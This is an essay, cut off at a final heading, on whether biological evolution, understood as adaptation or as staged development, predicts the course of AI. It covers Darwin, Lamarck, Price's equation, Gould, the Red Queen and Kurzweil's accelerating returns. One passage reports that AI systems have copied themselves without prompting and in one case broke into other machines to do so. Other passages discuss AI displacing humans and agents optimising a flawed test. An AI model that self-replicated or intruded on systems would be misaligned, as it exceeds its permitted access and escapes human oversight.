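# Does Biological Evolution Predict the Future of Intelligence? Adaptation, Development and the Pace of Change in AI

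## Two meanings of evolution and how forecasts use them

People who try to foresee the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from biological evolution, which produced the human brain, but they do not all mean the same thing by "evolution". For most biologists, evolution is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others in the conditions of the time. Evolution in this sense is adaptation, and it has no built-in direction. In an older sense, still common outside biology, evolution is development, an ordered advance through stages, like the growth of an embryo, usually toward greater complexity or intelligence.

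Each meaning of evolution leads to a different kind of forecast. The forecast "AI will adapt to whatever its makers and markets reward" is based on adaptation. It doesn't specify an outcome, because AI's course would change if the rewards changed. "Superhuman intelligence is the next stage" is based on development, so the outcome is fixed and only the date is uncertain. The question is whether the history of life supports either forecast, and whether it gives any reason to expect AI's abilities to rise gradually or suddenly.

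*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes an adaptation forecast. It models AI agents that search for improvements to themselves. When the test that scores the agents measures the wrong thing, more searching only brings them to the wrong behavior sooner. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned of a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI would replace or at least dominate humans. A major transition is a change in how biological information is stored or passed on, or in what counts as an individual, such as the origin of multicellular life. Szathmáry made the warning conditional on a failure to act, and his argument concerns selection, which belongs to adaptation, although the phrase "major transition" is easy to read as a next-stage forecast.

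### Natural selection in outline

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the theory of natural selection in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. The theory starts from the fact that any population would grow geometrically if unchecked. Because food and nesting sites are limited and predators and diseases kill, only some of the young live to breed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the rest to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes and discusses. Individuals differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection). Darwin gave the example of wolves with especially long legs, which run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which also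 have long legs.

Fitness is the expected number of descendants a variant leaves in a given environment. Small differences in fitness can have large effects over many generations. Suppose one wolf in a hundred has long legs, the trait passes intact from parent to young, and long-legged wolves leave 10 percent more young than the rest. The ratio of long-legged to ordinary wolves then grows by 10 percent each generation, and after about 48 generations half the wolves have long legs.

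Which traits selection favors depends on the environment. Long legs take food to grow, so where prey is slow and winters are hard, they might lower a wolf's fitness, and short legs would then spread. Selection can also keep a population stable. Darwin used it to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower: the mixture helps the plants cross with one another. Over many generations, selection can also build complicated organs, as when a light-sensitive patch becomes an eye. But selection favors a trait only when it leads to more offspring, and none of Lewontin's three principles involves complexity or intelligence.

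### From scrolls and embryos to species

In classical Latin, *evolutio* meant the unrolling of a scroll. Oxford University Press's *The evolution of the word 'evolution'*, which draws on the Oxford English Dictionary, traces the English word to a 1616 translation of a Greek manual of military drill, where it meant a maneuver. Other writers of the time used it for any opening out or revealing.

The first biologists to use the word "evolution" meant the unfolding of something already complete. In 1744 the Swiss anatomist Albrecht von Haller applied it to preformation, the theory that an organism's parts already exist in the germ and need only unfold (Striekwold, 2013). Preformationists had a serious argument that the whole animal must be there from the start, since a heart cannot beat without nerves and nerves cannot live without a heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's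 *Evolutionary Thought Before Darwin* (2019), the word continued to refer mainly to the growth of the individual embryo until the second half of the nineteenth century.

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a zoologist at the natural history museum in Paris, had by then worked out the first coherent theory of how species change. In *Zoological Philosophy* (1809), he described every animal as the product of two causes. One is a tendency of living bodies to become more complex, which by itself would arrange animals in a regular series from simplest to most complex. The other is circumstance, which makes animals depart from that series. New surroundings create new needs, which lead to new habits. Habitual use enlarges an organ, disuse shrinks it, and the young inherit the change. As an example, he cited domestic ducks and geese, which had lost the ability to make high, long flights.

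In Lamarck's theory, the main cause of change was a tendency toward complexity, which carried life from one major group to the next. The inheritance of acquired traits, for which he is now remembered, was a lesser cause that fitted animals to their local conditions. He ranked the groups mainly by how elaborate their nervous systems were, so the series was close to a ladder of intelligence. He thought animals would have climbed it even in a perfectly uniform world. The geologist Charles Lyell brought "evolution" into English as a word for this theory in 1832, according to *Evolution* (2018), an essay on the word's Victorian history.

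The English philosopher Herbert Spencer used the development of the embryo as a model for all progress. German embryologists had shown that an egg begins as uniform material, that a difference appears between two parts of it, and that each part then divides into further unlike parts until the adult forms. In the essay *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), Spencer called this change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous "the law of all progress" and applied it to the Earth, living things, government, industry, language and art. In the English textile trade, for example, districts that had all done the same work began to specialize once roads were good, with calico in one county and woolens in another. Spencer defined progress by the structure that all the cases shared, not by its benefit to people. The American popularizer Edward Youmans, a great admirer, conceded in *Herbert Spencer and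 the Doctrine of Evolution* that the 1857 account left out spontaneous variations and the selection of favorable ones.

That omission matters for forecasting. A chick embryo's development is predictable because the embryo inherits the means to develop from parents that developed the same way, and because embryologists have watched the process many times. Neither is true of an economy, or of life on Earth as a whole, which has run only once. Spencer's cases may well show a common pattern in the past, but they do not provide a mechanism that would produce the next step.

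Darwin wrote of "descent with modification" and did not use the noun "evolution" in the 1859 *Origin*, although "evolved" is the book's last word. Oxford University Press's history suggests that he avoided the noun because it still implied the unfolding of a prearranged plan or a miniature embryo. Spencer and others popularized it anyway, and Darwin adopted it in *The Descent of Man* (1871) and the sixth edition of the *Origin* (1872).

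Darwin took over the word but not the idea, as a letter he wrote in December of that year shows. The American paleontologist Alpheus Hyatt had studied ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid. He believed that features of old age in earlier species appeared in the prime of life in later ones, and that the last species of a series were degraded. On this view, a lineage would develop and decline as an individual does. Darwin's reply, *To Alpheus Hyatt*, suggested that some of the features might come from what he called laws of growth, and that the last ammonites might have become simpler because more successful competitors had pushed them into simpler conditions of life, to which they readapted. He was firm that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists", and remarked that writers seldom said what they meant by progressive development.

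Darwin's wording rules out only an innate drive of the kind Lamarck proposed. It leaves open whether complexity or intelligence has risen over time, and whether selection might raise them under some conditions, though Darwin had already written in the *Origin* that selection does not necessarily bring advance. A forecast of a next stage therefore needs a mechanism other than an innate tendency, and modern stage theorists try to supply one.

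### What an analogy carries over

Most forecasts that start from evolution are arguments by analogy. An analogy has a source, the case people know better, and a target, the case they want to understand. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds in both cases, whether or not the things related look alike. People who argue by analogy start from known similarities between the source and target, then infer that the target probably shares some further feature of the source.

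The strength of such an argument depends on how the known features are connected to the inferred one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a weak example and a strong one. In the weak example, from 1785, Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. The argument is weak because having a moon has little connection to having inhabitants. In the strong example, from 1769, Joseph Priestley started from the fact that a uniform hollow shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, which follows from gravity's weakening with the square of distance. Since a charged hollow shell showed no electrical influence inside either, he suggested that electrical force obeys the same law, and it does.

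For evolution and AI, the main correspondences and differences look like this:

| | Living populations (source) | AI systems (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Where variants come from | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Changes that engineers, and increasingly AI systems, make to code and training |
| How variants pass on | DNA | Copied programs, trained networks and known methods |
| Which variants last | Those that leave more offspring | Those that score well, sell or win more computing power |
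| Size and aim of a change | Usually small, and random with respect to need | Sometimes a complete redesign, made for a purpose |
| Control of reproduction | Nobody, except in farming and breeding | At present, mostly people |

The adaptation forecast applies one relation from biology to AI, that whatever gets copied more becomes more common. This relation holds wherever there is variation, heredity and selection. The differences in the last two rows change its speed and direction, but it still holds. The next-stage forecast applies a different relation, that one stage leads to the next. Anyone making this forecast has to show that this relation exists in the history of life before comparing that history with AI.

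People also use the comparison with different degrees of commitment, sometimes only as an illustration. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 AI agents had taken about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried many approaches, shared what they found and built on what worked, and Lo and Zhao note the resemblance to evolution. The comparison describes the agents' work well but doesn't imply a forecast.

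A writer who offers the comparison as evidence has more to prove, because the relation must be real in biology and must still hold despite the known differences between biology and AI. Darwin gave a similar analogy little weight. He wrote to the botanist John Henslow in 1860 that the success of animal breeders made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". For the rest of his case, he relied on the facts that natural selection explained.

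Some forecasts use evolution literally, claiming that AI systems evolve by natural selection or soon will. This claim depends on whether AI systems meet Lewontin's principles, not on whether they resemble animals. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, places current AI development in the breeder group and calls it domesticated evolution. Müller and colleagues answer in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in one case broke into other machines to do so, though they grant that this did not result from evolution. Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous but disagree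 about how close it is.

Even if the literal claim is right, it does not support a next-stage forecast. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide which programs get computing power. Without further assumptions, fitness in the model may not rise and can fall toward zero. When it does rise, the programs move toward whatever the people allocating computing power reward.

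### Four kinds of sudden change

By the end of the eighteenth century, "evolutionary" also meant gradual, as opposed to "revolutionary". The contrast appeared in biology too, where Georges Cuvier, Lamarck's younger colleague and opponent in Paris, divided the past into ages of distinct animals and plants, separated by violent *révolutions* and mass extinctions. Anyone who calls progress in AI "evolutionary" may therefore be implying, without arguing for it, that it will be slow and smooth. "Gradual" and "revolutionary" each combine four separate matters.

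The rate of change is distinct from a discontinuity, which is a jump away from the earlier trend. A quantity that doubles every year changes fast but stays on its trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to make the same progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record has risen by one kilometer an hour each year and then rises by twenty in a single year, that is a discontinuity of twenty years.

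A new mechanism is something else again. Lo and Zhao compare three. In Darwinian evolution individuals cannot change their inherited behavior, and the population improves only as the better-adapted multiply. In Lamarckian evolution individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution they also generate several variants of themselves, keep the best, and decide how many to try. The model measures how badly a population is adapted by the growth it loses. If one action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the population chooses it, while the rest choose the alternative, which succeeds whenever the first fails, the expected loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

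p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The loss is zero when f equals p. With p at 0.7 and f at 0.5, it is about 0.08, or roughly 8 percent of growth each generation. When learning works well enough, the loss shrinks faster under Lamarckian than under Darwinian evolution, and faster still under agent-directed evolution. But Lo and Zhao compare the mechanisms by the long-run exponential rate at which the loss declines, so in their model a new mechanism can speed up the decline without producing a jump. Trying more variants has diminishing returns. In the most favorable case, the gain in speed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. On harder problems, the gain levels off.

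The fourth matter is the size of the effect, which can be large and abrupt when nothing else is. If someone leaves a bath running, the bathroom floor may stay dry for half an hour before the water reaches the rim and comes through the ceiling of the room below. A person watching only that ceiling would call the change sudden, even though the tap ran at a constant rate, the water rose steadily and no new mechanism came in.

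## Why adaptation does not by itself produce progress

If living things have no innate tendency to advance, any long rise in their complexity or intelligence needs another cause. Darwin thought that natural selection had produced such a rise in most lines of descent, but that it did not have to. He argued for both points in the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), in a section on how far "organisation" tends to advance.

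### Why simple creatures persist

Darwin needed a standard of advance, and he complained that naturalists had not agreed on one. Some ranked sharks highest among the fishes because they come nearest to amphibians, while others chose the ordinary bony fishes as the most fishlike. Darwin's own standard was how far an adult's parts differ from one another and specialize in different functions, including how far its brain has developed. He expected selection to lead to advance in this sense, because specialized organs work better and so benefit the animals that have them.

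Lamarck thought all animals tended to become more complex, so he had to explain why so many simple ones still existed. He supposed that new simple forms kept arising from nonliving matter. Darwin did not need this assumption, because selection in his theory need not bring advance. If an intestinal worm, or even an earthworm, would gain nothing from a more elaborate body, selection would leave it much as it was, perhaps for ages. Advanced forms also seldom drive out simple ones, because the two rarely compete. The lancelet, a small and very simple fishlike animal, had only one competitor on its barren stretch of Brazilian shore, an odd kind of worm, so sharks would not displace it.

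Complexity can also do harm. Darwin thought a more complex body was more delicate and more likely to malfunction. Physiologists of his day believed that a highly active brain needs warm blood, and therefore air, which puts mammals living in water at a disadvantage because they have to come up to breathe. Biologists now emphasize how much energy a brain uses. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. An animal with a larger brain has to find more food or use less energy for something else, such as growth or reproduction.

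Lineages often lose organs that no longer help the animal survive or reproduce. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, hatches as a swimming larva with limbs, but the adult is a mass of threads growing through the body of a crab. Several kinds of cavefish descend from sighted fish and have no working eyes. Darwin could not see how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed their loss to disuse. Biologists can now explain the loss without assuming that the young inherit the effects of disuse. Eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use energy, so a fish without them needs less food. Once eyes are useless, selection also stops removing the mutations that damage them.

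Whole life cycles can become simpler too. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) discuss plants and animals that have evolved from breeding over several seasons to putting all their reproductive effort into one or a few attempts. This can be an advantage where predators or other dangers make an adult unlikely to survive to another season. Some species have made the change quickly by evolutionary standards, which Veit and colleagues take as a sign that elaborate life cycles may be hard to maintain.

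Darwin's expectation of general advance therefore depends on the assumption that specialized organs give organisms a net advantage in most environments. He may have been right, but the assumption doesn't follow from variation, heredity and selection.

### Selection as a covariance

An equation that George Price, an American working in London, published in 1970 makes this exact. For the part of evolutionary change that comes from selection, it gives

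change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w,

where z is any measurable trait and w is fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and negative when they tend to have lower fitness.

Suppose a population consists of three groups of equal size, with problem-solving ability z of 1, 2 and 3, and that fitness is 1 + 0.1z, or 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The covariance between ability and fitness is the average product of each group's deviations from the mean ability (−1, 0 and 1) and the mean fitness (−0.1, 0 and 0.1), which is about 0.067. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.2 gives a rise in mean ability of about 0.056 in one generation. Now suppose that food is scarce and the tissue behind the ability uses more energy than it helps obtain, so that fitness is 1 − 0.1z. The covariance is the same size but negative, the mean fitness is 0.8,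 and mean ability falls by about 0.083. Only the environment differs between the two cases.

Even in the favorable environment, the rise in mean ability soon stops. After about 58 generations, 99 percent of the population belongs to the group with ability 3, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. Further progress requires new variants. The full equation also includes a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. If offspring in the favorable environment averaged 0.1 less ability than their parents, mean ability would drop by about 0.044 per generation despite selection for higher ability.

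In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) accepts that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own. The equation separates selection from everything else that changes a population, but to make a forecast, a biologist must first find out how fitness depends on the trait. For intelligence, that means finding out where and when it increases fitness.

Selection cannot lower mean fitness in this way. If z is fitness, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which is never negative. *The Price Equation Program* derives a result of this kind and compares it to the "fundamental theorem" of the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the example, selection raises mean fitness from 1.2 to about 1.206 in the favorable environment and from 0.8 to about 0.808 in the harsh one, although ability falls in the second. In both cases, selection improves the population's fit to the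 conditions of that generation, but the next generation may face different ones.

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould stressed that adaptation does not by itself produce progress. Seas advance and retreat and climates warm and cool in no lasting direction, so a lineage that adapts to its surroundings should show no lasting direction either. The evolutionary biologist George Williams had written in 1966 that nothing in the basic structure of the theory of natural selection suggested cumulative progress. Desmond's *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress* applies the argument even to the ability to process information. Selection may well have favored that ability in most environments so far, but it would act against it if unchanging environments became more common. The theory alone therefore gives no reason to expect a lasting rise in the ability.

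In the numerical example, mean ability also falls slightly, from 2 to about 1.97, after one favorable and one harsh environment. The most able group's fitness varies between 1.3 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.91, while the least able group's fitness varies only between 1.1 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.99.

Desmond, however, argues that change from place to place and over time itself creates selection, which in the long run favors species better able to exploit varied conditions. If he is right, selection has a direction that does not depend on any particular environment, toward life that can use a wider range of conditions. But organisms can do this without a brain, as some bacteria do when they form tough spores to survive bad conditions.

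### A random walk away from a wall

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. Gould's best-known argument is that this increase could have happened without anything pushing organisms toward complexity. He compared evolution to a drunkard staggering at random along a sidewalk, with the wall of a bar on one side. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so any lasting movement is away from it.

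Suppose a large crowd of drunkards starts at a wall. Each takes one step at a time, toward the wall or away from it with equal chance, except that anyone touching the wall must step away. Without the wall, the crowd would spread equally in both directions and its average position would not move. The wall in effect folds one half of the crowd onto the other, so the average distance from it after n steps is about √(2n/π), which is 8 steps after 100 and 80 steps after 10,000. About one drunkard in a thousand is more than 33 steps from the wall after 100 steps, and more than 330 after 10,000. Yet the most common position is two steps from the wall in both cases.

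Gould wrote in Scientific American that chemistry and physics made life start near the least complexity a living thing can have, a limit he called a wall. Bacteria have stayed near that limit and remained the most common form of life, while a few lineages have become more complex and extended the range upward. Biologists call this kind of rise a passive trend, in which lineages spread randomly away from a lower limit with no bias toward increase. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases across lineages.

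A critic in Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002) noted that Gould resisted the idea of rising complexity in 1989, but by 1996 allowed that both the maximum and the average might have grown. He still denied that this growth was progress, since he thought it was random. A passive trend of this kind also slows over time. Distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long.

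Ekstig (2014), in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, objects to comparing evolution to a drunkard's random walk. A drunkard keeps moving and often wanders back, whereas most species change little for millions of years and large losses of complexity are rare outside parasites. He proposes that competition from established neighbors keeps most species at their level of complexity, and that selection raises complexity mainly at the upper end of the range. His objection applies to a literal random walk, but his alternative requires greater complexity to be advantageous at the upper end, and he supports that with qualitative reasoning rather than measurements.

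A passive trend does not rule out selection either. Suppose selection makes half of all lineages more complex and the other half simpler, depending on where they live. Every change would then be an adaptation, and the trend would still be passive. Desmond makes this point against those who take "passive" to mean "without selection". Gould's argument shows that a rising maximum is poor evidence of a drive toward complexity, but it does not rule one out. To test for a drive, paleontologists have to look at lineages well above the minimum possible complexity and count increases and decreases in complexity.

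### Complexity without selection for it

Other theorists go further than Gould and argue that complexity tends to increase even when selection does not favor it. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a "zero-force evolutionary law." According to this law, as described in *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution*, diversity and complexity increase on average in any evolving system free of selection, other forces and constraints. Complexity here means the number of kinds of parts, or how much the parts differ.

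If an animal starts with a row of identical vertebrae, and mutations independently lengthen or shorten each one by 0.1 millimeters at a time, then after 100 such changes to each, the lengths will typically differ from their average by about a millimeter. This happens by chance, because identical parts can only become less alike, and parts that already differ can become more different in many more ways than they can become identical again.

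This kind of complexity is not necessarily connected to ability. A backbone of randomly uneven vertebrae is more complex by the definition and probably worse to run with, so selection would normally keep the vertebrae even. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* treats the law as a null model, a baseline for comparison, because organisms are seldom if ever free of selection and constraint. Constraints are evidently strong. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the outlines of 944 living specimens with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms took up only about 0.04 percent of the artificial shapes' range, and they avoided the shapes that mixed dense and sparse regions most unevenly.

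Constructive neutral evolution is a more specific mechanism, known mainly from molecules and cells. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains it with gene duplication, among other cases. When a gene is accidentally copied, the organism has a spare. A mutation that stops the original from doing part of its job would once have been harmful, but the spare can now do that part. The mutation can therefore spread by chance, most easily in a small population. Later, another mutation may stop the spare from doing a different part of the job. The organism then needs two genes to do what one did before, and selection removes any descendant that loses either of them. The process tends to run in one direction because mutations that break a function are much more common than mutations that restore one.

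Nothing in this sequence makes the organism better at anything. Some single-celled parasites, the kinetoplastids, store certain genes in a garbled form and need elaborate machinery to edit the copies before use. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues judge the resulting proteins rather unremarkable. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* cites experimental work in fungi by Finnigan and colleagues on a ring of proteins in a cellular pump, which showed how such a ring can come to need different proteins in places that copies of one protein used to fill.

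Selection can still put such structures to use later, so the neutral and adaptive accounts may both be true of the same organ at different times. It is much less clear whether the neutral route matters for minds. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* argues that behavior could become more complicated in this way, but acknowledges that the evidence so far is limited. The lesson for forecasters is that complexity and ability can each rise without the other.

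### Arms races and cumulative adaptation

The zoologist Richard Dawkins was Gould's best-known opponent on progress, but they agreed about much of the biology. According to Sterelny's *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, both held that natural selection builds complex capacities such as human vision and bat echolocation gradually, with each generation only slightly different from the last.

In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's book *Full House*, Dawkins objected to Gould's measure of progress. Gould had asked whether life as a whole moves toward greater complexity, a quality on which people happen to score well. Dawkins asked whether a lineage accumulates improvements in how well it fits its way of life. By that measure the evolution of the eye was progressive, because each improvement in focusing or resolution built on earlier ones. Both answers can be correct, because most living things can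 remain bacteria while the eyes of one group of animals improve for millions of years.

Dawkins also answered the argument from random environments. The weather has no tendency to get worse for gazelles, but selection tends to make cheetahs better at hunting them. When enemies are the important part of an environment, it keeps changing in one direction, and so does the selection it causes. The result is an arms race, in which each side escalates its attack or defense to counter the other's adaptations. An arms race can drive sustained progress in speed, armor or venom, and in intelligence if outwitting the enemy is the most efficient way to win.

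An arms race improves whichever traits decide the contest. Newts that escape predators by being poisonous evolve to be more poisonous, not more intelligent. Drawbacks also limit the improvement. Gazelles that evolve ever longer and lighter legs will at some point break them too often, and selection for speed then stops. The race ends if either side dies out or the predator switches to other prey. Dawkins did not infer a general scale of progress from arms races, and Ekstig notes that he firmly rejected ranking living animals as higher or lower.

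### The Red Queen

Even while an arms race lasts, it may leave neither side better off. Suppose wolves catch a deer in one chase out of ten, and the outcome depends only on the difference in speed between the two species. If both become ten kilometers an hour faster, they have made great progress in speed, but the wolves still catch a deer in one chase out of ten.

The paleontologist Leigh Van Valen named the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as possible to stay where she is. He was trying to explain a pattern in the fossil record. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of some 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates within a group stay constant over very long intervals. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* states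 more carefully that, in the same ecological setting, a group's chance of dying out in the next interval does not depend on its age.

If each genus has a 5 percent chance of extinction per million years, for example, half of any starting set will be gone after about 13.5 million years, and half of the survivors after another 13.5 million. A genus that has adapted for 50 million years is no safer than a new one. Van Valen argued that this is because its competitors, predators and parasites have been adapting too. *Running with the Red Queen* contrasts his view with the older picture of a species climbing a hill and stopping at the top. In Van Valen's view, evolution never stops, but average relative fitness stays constant.

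The fossil pattern doesn't prove the explanation, because accidents that struck old and new groups alike, such as volcanic eruptions, would produce the same constant risk without any arms race. *Decline in extinction rates* reports that average extinction rates among genera and families have fallen since the Cambrian period began, about 540 million years ago. Later groups may have been better at surviving, but rates would also fall if families came to contain more species, since a family dies out only when its last species does.

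Van Valen's assumption that one species' gain must be another's loss is also open to doubt. *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* bases it on the premise that the energy available to living things is roughly constant. That may be a fair approximation within one forest over a few million years, but not over the whole history of life, since the first forests greatly increased the energy that living things captured on land.

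Biologists also use "Red Queen" for a process that brings no progress even in absolute terms. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* distinguishes arms races, in which one new variant after another takes over the population, from fluctuating selection. In fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage. A rare type then spreads until it is common, the parasites adapt to it, and another rare type gains the advantage. The hosts keep evolving, but they may cycle through the same few types.

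### Whether evolution gets better at evolving

Dawkins also suggested that some innovations improve a lineage's capacity to evolve. For instance, a body built from repeated segments can gain or modify a segment without a redesign of the rest. Biologists call this capacity evolvability, meaning the ability to produce heritable variation that selection can use. If evolvability rises over time, later adaptation could be faster or reach further than earlier adaptation, and progress might build on itself.

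Selection cannot favor a feature for being useful a million years from now. Evolvability has to provide a benefit within a reasonable time, or come as a side effect of something that does. Both can happen. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment by Barnett and colleagues (2025), who forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. In one lineage, a regulatory gene evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch, so the lineage's descendants could adapt each time the conditions changed. In another experiment, strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein made it more tolerant of mutations, and it then evolved a new color more quickly.

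The bacteria became better at moving between two states that their ancestors had already met many times. This made them more evolvable, but the gain depended on an environment that kept switching back and forth. If conditions had stayed the same, a gene that mutated so readily would mostly have produced badly adapted offspring.

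## Theories that evolution develops toward greater intelligence

If gains in evolvability kept building on one another, adaptation would start to look like development, because each advance would bring the next one sooner regardless of local conditions. Several theorists have argued that the history of life follows this pattern and that machines are its next stage.

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, was among the first to propose such a theory. In his letter "Darwin among the Machines", printed in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he described machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He thought machines were advancing far faster than any animal had, with people selecting them as breeders select animals. He expected them to succeed us and to keep us much as we keep horses and dogs. Butler called this outcome a question of time,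 but he also urged his readers to destroy every machine, which makes sense only if people could still prevent it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, placed the cause of evolution's development toward intelligence in matter itself. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he held that all matter has an inner, mental side, which grows stronger as matter takes on more complex forms. He expected human minds to draw together into a single consciousness at the Omega Point. His theory extends Lamarck's tendency toward complexity to the whole universe. Teilhard offered no way to measure this tendency apart from the rise it was supposed to explain.

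### The law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution works by positive feedback, because each stage uses the more capable methods that the last stage produced. This mechanism needs no inner tendency. He applies the rule to both life and technology. In *Kurzweil's Law*, he writes that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to make better technology. For example, engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. Half a century later, Kurzweil noted, a designer chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

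An appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns this feedback into a model. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give

dW/dt = kW,

where k is a constant. The solution is exponential growth. If k is 0.1 per year, knowledge doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the assumptions hold.

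The result depends on how much each gain in knowledge speeds up the next. The exponent p represents this effect in a more general equation, dW/dt = kWᵖ. Suppose that W starts at 1 and k is again 0.1. If p is 1, W reaches about 7 after 20 years and 22,000 after 100. If p is 0.5, because discoveries become harder to make, W reaches only 4 after 20 years and 36 after 100, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 2, W becomes infinite in year 10, so the model must break down before then. All three cases have positive feedback. Kurzweil considers his own assumption conservative, since innovations usually multiply one another's effects, but the value of p has to be measured.

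*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Ray Kurzweil's repeated claim that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a human can. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity.

Kurzweil (2006) cites milestones in the history of life as evidence that the acceleration began long before computers. He says the Cambrian explosion, in which the main animal body plans appeared, took ten million years and was a hundred times faster than the stage before it. *Homo sapiens* then evolved in a few hundred thousand years.

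Critics object that people choose such milestones in hindsight and know recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian picks one milestone for every tenfold step back in time, from 100,000 years ago to a million, ten million and so on. Going forward in time, each gap between milestones is a tenth as long as the one before it, so change seems to accelerate toward the historian's own lifetime. A historian in the year 1000 who used the same method would have seen the same acceleration toward the year 1000. In response to the charge of selective choice, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, but their compilers all looked back from roughly the same date.

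Other milestones show much less acceleration. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, agree with Kurzweil that evolution speeds up. Yet they date the first life to 3.5 billion years ago, cells with a nucleus to 2 billion, multicellular life to 1 billion and the human genus to 3 million. The intervals between these milestones are about 1.5, 1 and 1 billion years. They argue that the steps became larger. That may be right, but showing this would require an agreed measure of complexity.

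### Development without a parent

John Smart, an American systems theorist, accepts that much of evolution is unpredictable. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) divides change into two kinds of process. He calls processes "evolutionary" if they are random, creative and branching, and "developmental" if they converge on the same outcomes in a regular order, even when conditions vary. Identical twins show both, since they differ in their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains but look alike and mature at similar rates. Smart treats natural selection as a product of the two kinds of process working together, so he uses "evolution" more narrowly than most biologists do.

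On this view, branching determines most details of life's history, while development fixes a few outcomes. Smart thinks that fast swimmers on any Earth-like planet would evolve streamlined fins, because the physics of water is the same everywhere. He relies on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. He also expects intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate and move from living bodies into machines. His most speculative hypothesis is that advanced intelligence will soon, by cosmic standards, end up in computers that resemble black holes.

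An embryo's development is predictable because it has parents, and Smart needs an equivalent for the universe. He suggests that universes reproduce, and that ours inherited laws that favor the growth of intelligence. But nobody has observed another universe, and he grants that such models rest more on assumption than on knowledge. He also lacks other cases to compare. Dick and Lupisella, who edited the NASA collection that includes Smart's chapter, *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), acknowledge that people know of culture on only one planet.

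Development may not need a parent, however. A star like the Sun burns hydrogen for about ten billion years, swells into a red giant and ends as a white dwarf, all without a program inherited from a parent star. Astronomers can forecast the Sun's future because they understand the physics and can observe many stars of different ages. A known mechanism or a large number of cases could therefore justify calling a sequence developmental. Biologists have neither for the rise of intelligence, since they know of only one history of life and no physical law that leads from bacteria to brains. Separate lineages on Earth can partly substitute for separate histories, but they share a planet, distant ancestors and many genes.

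### Transitions that open new possibilities

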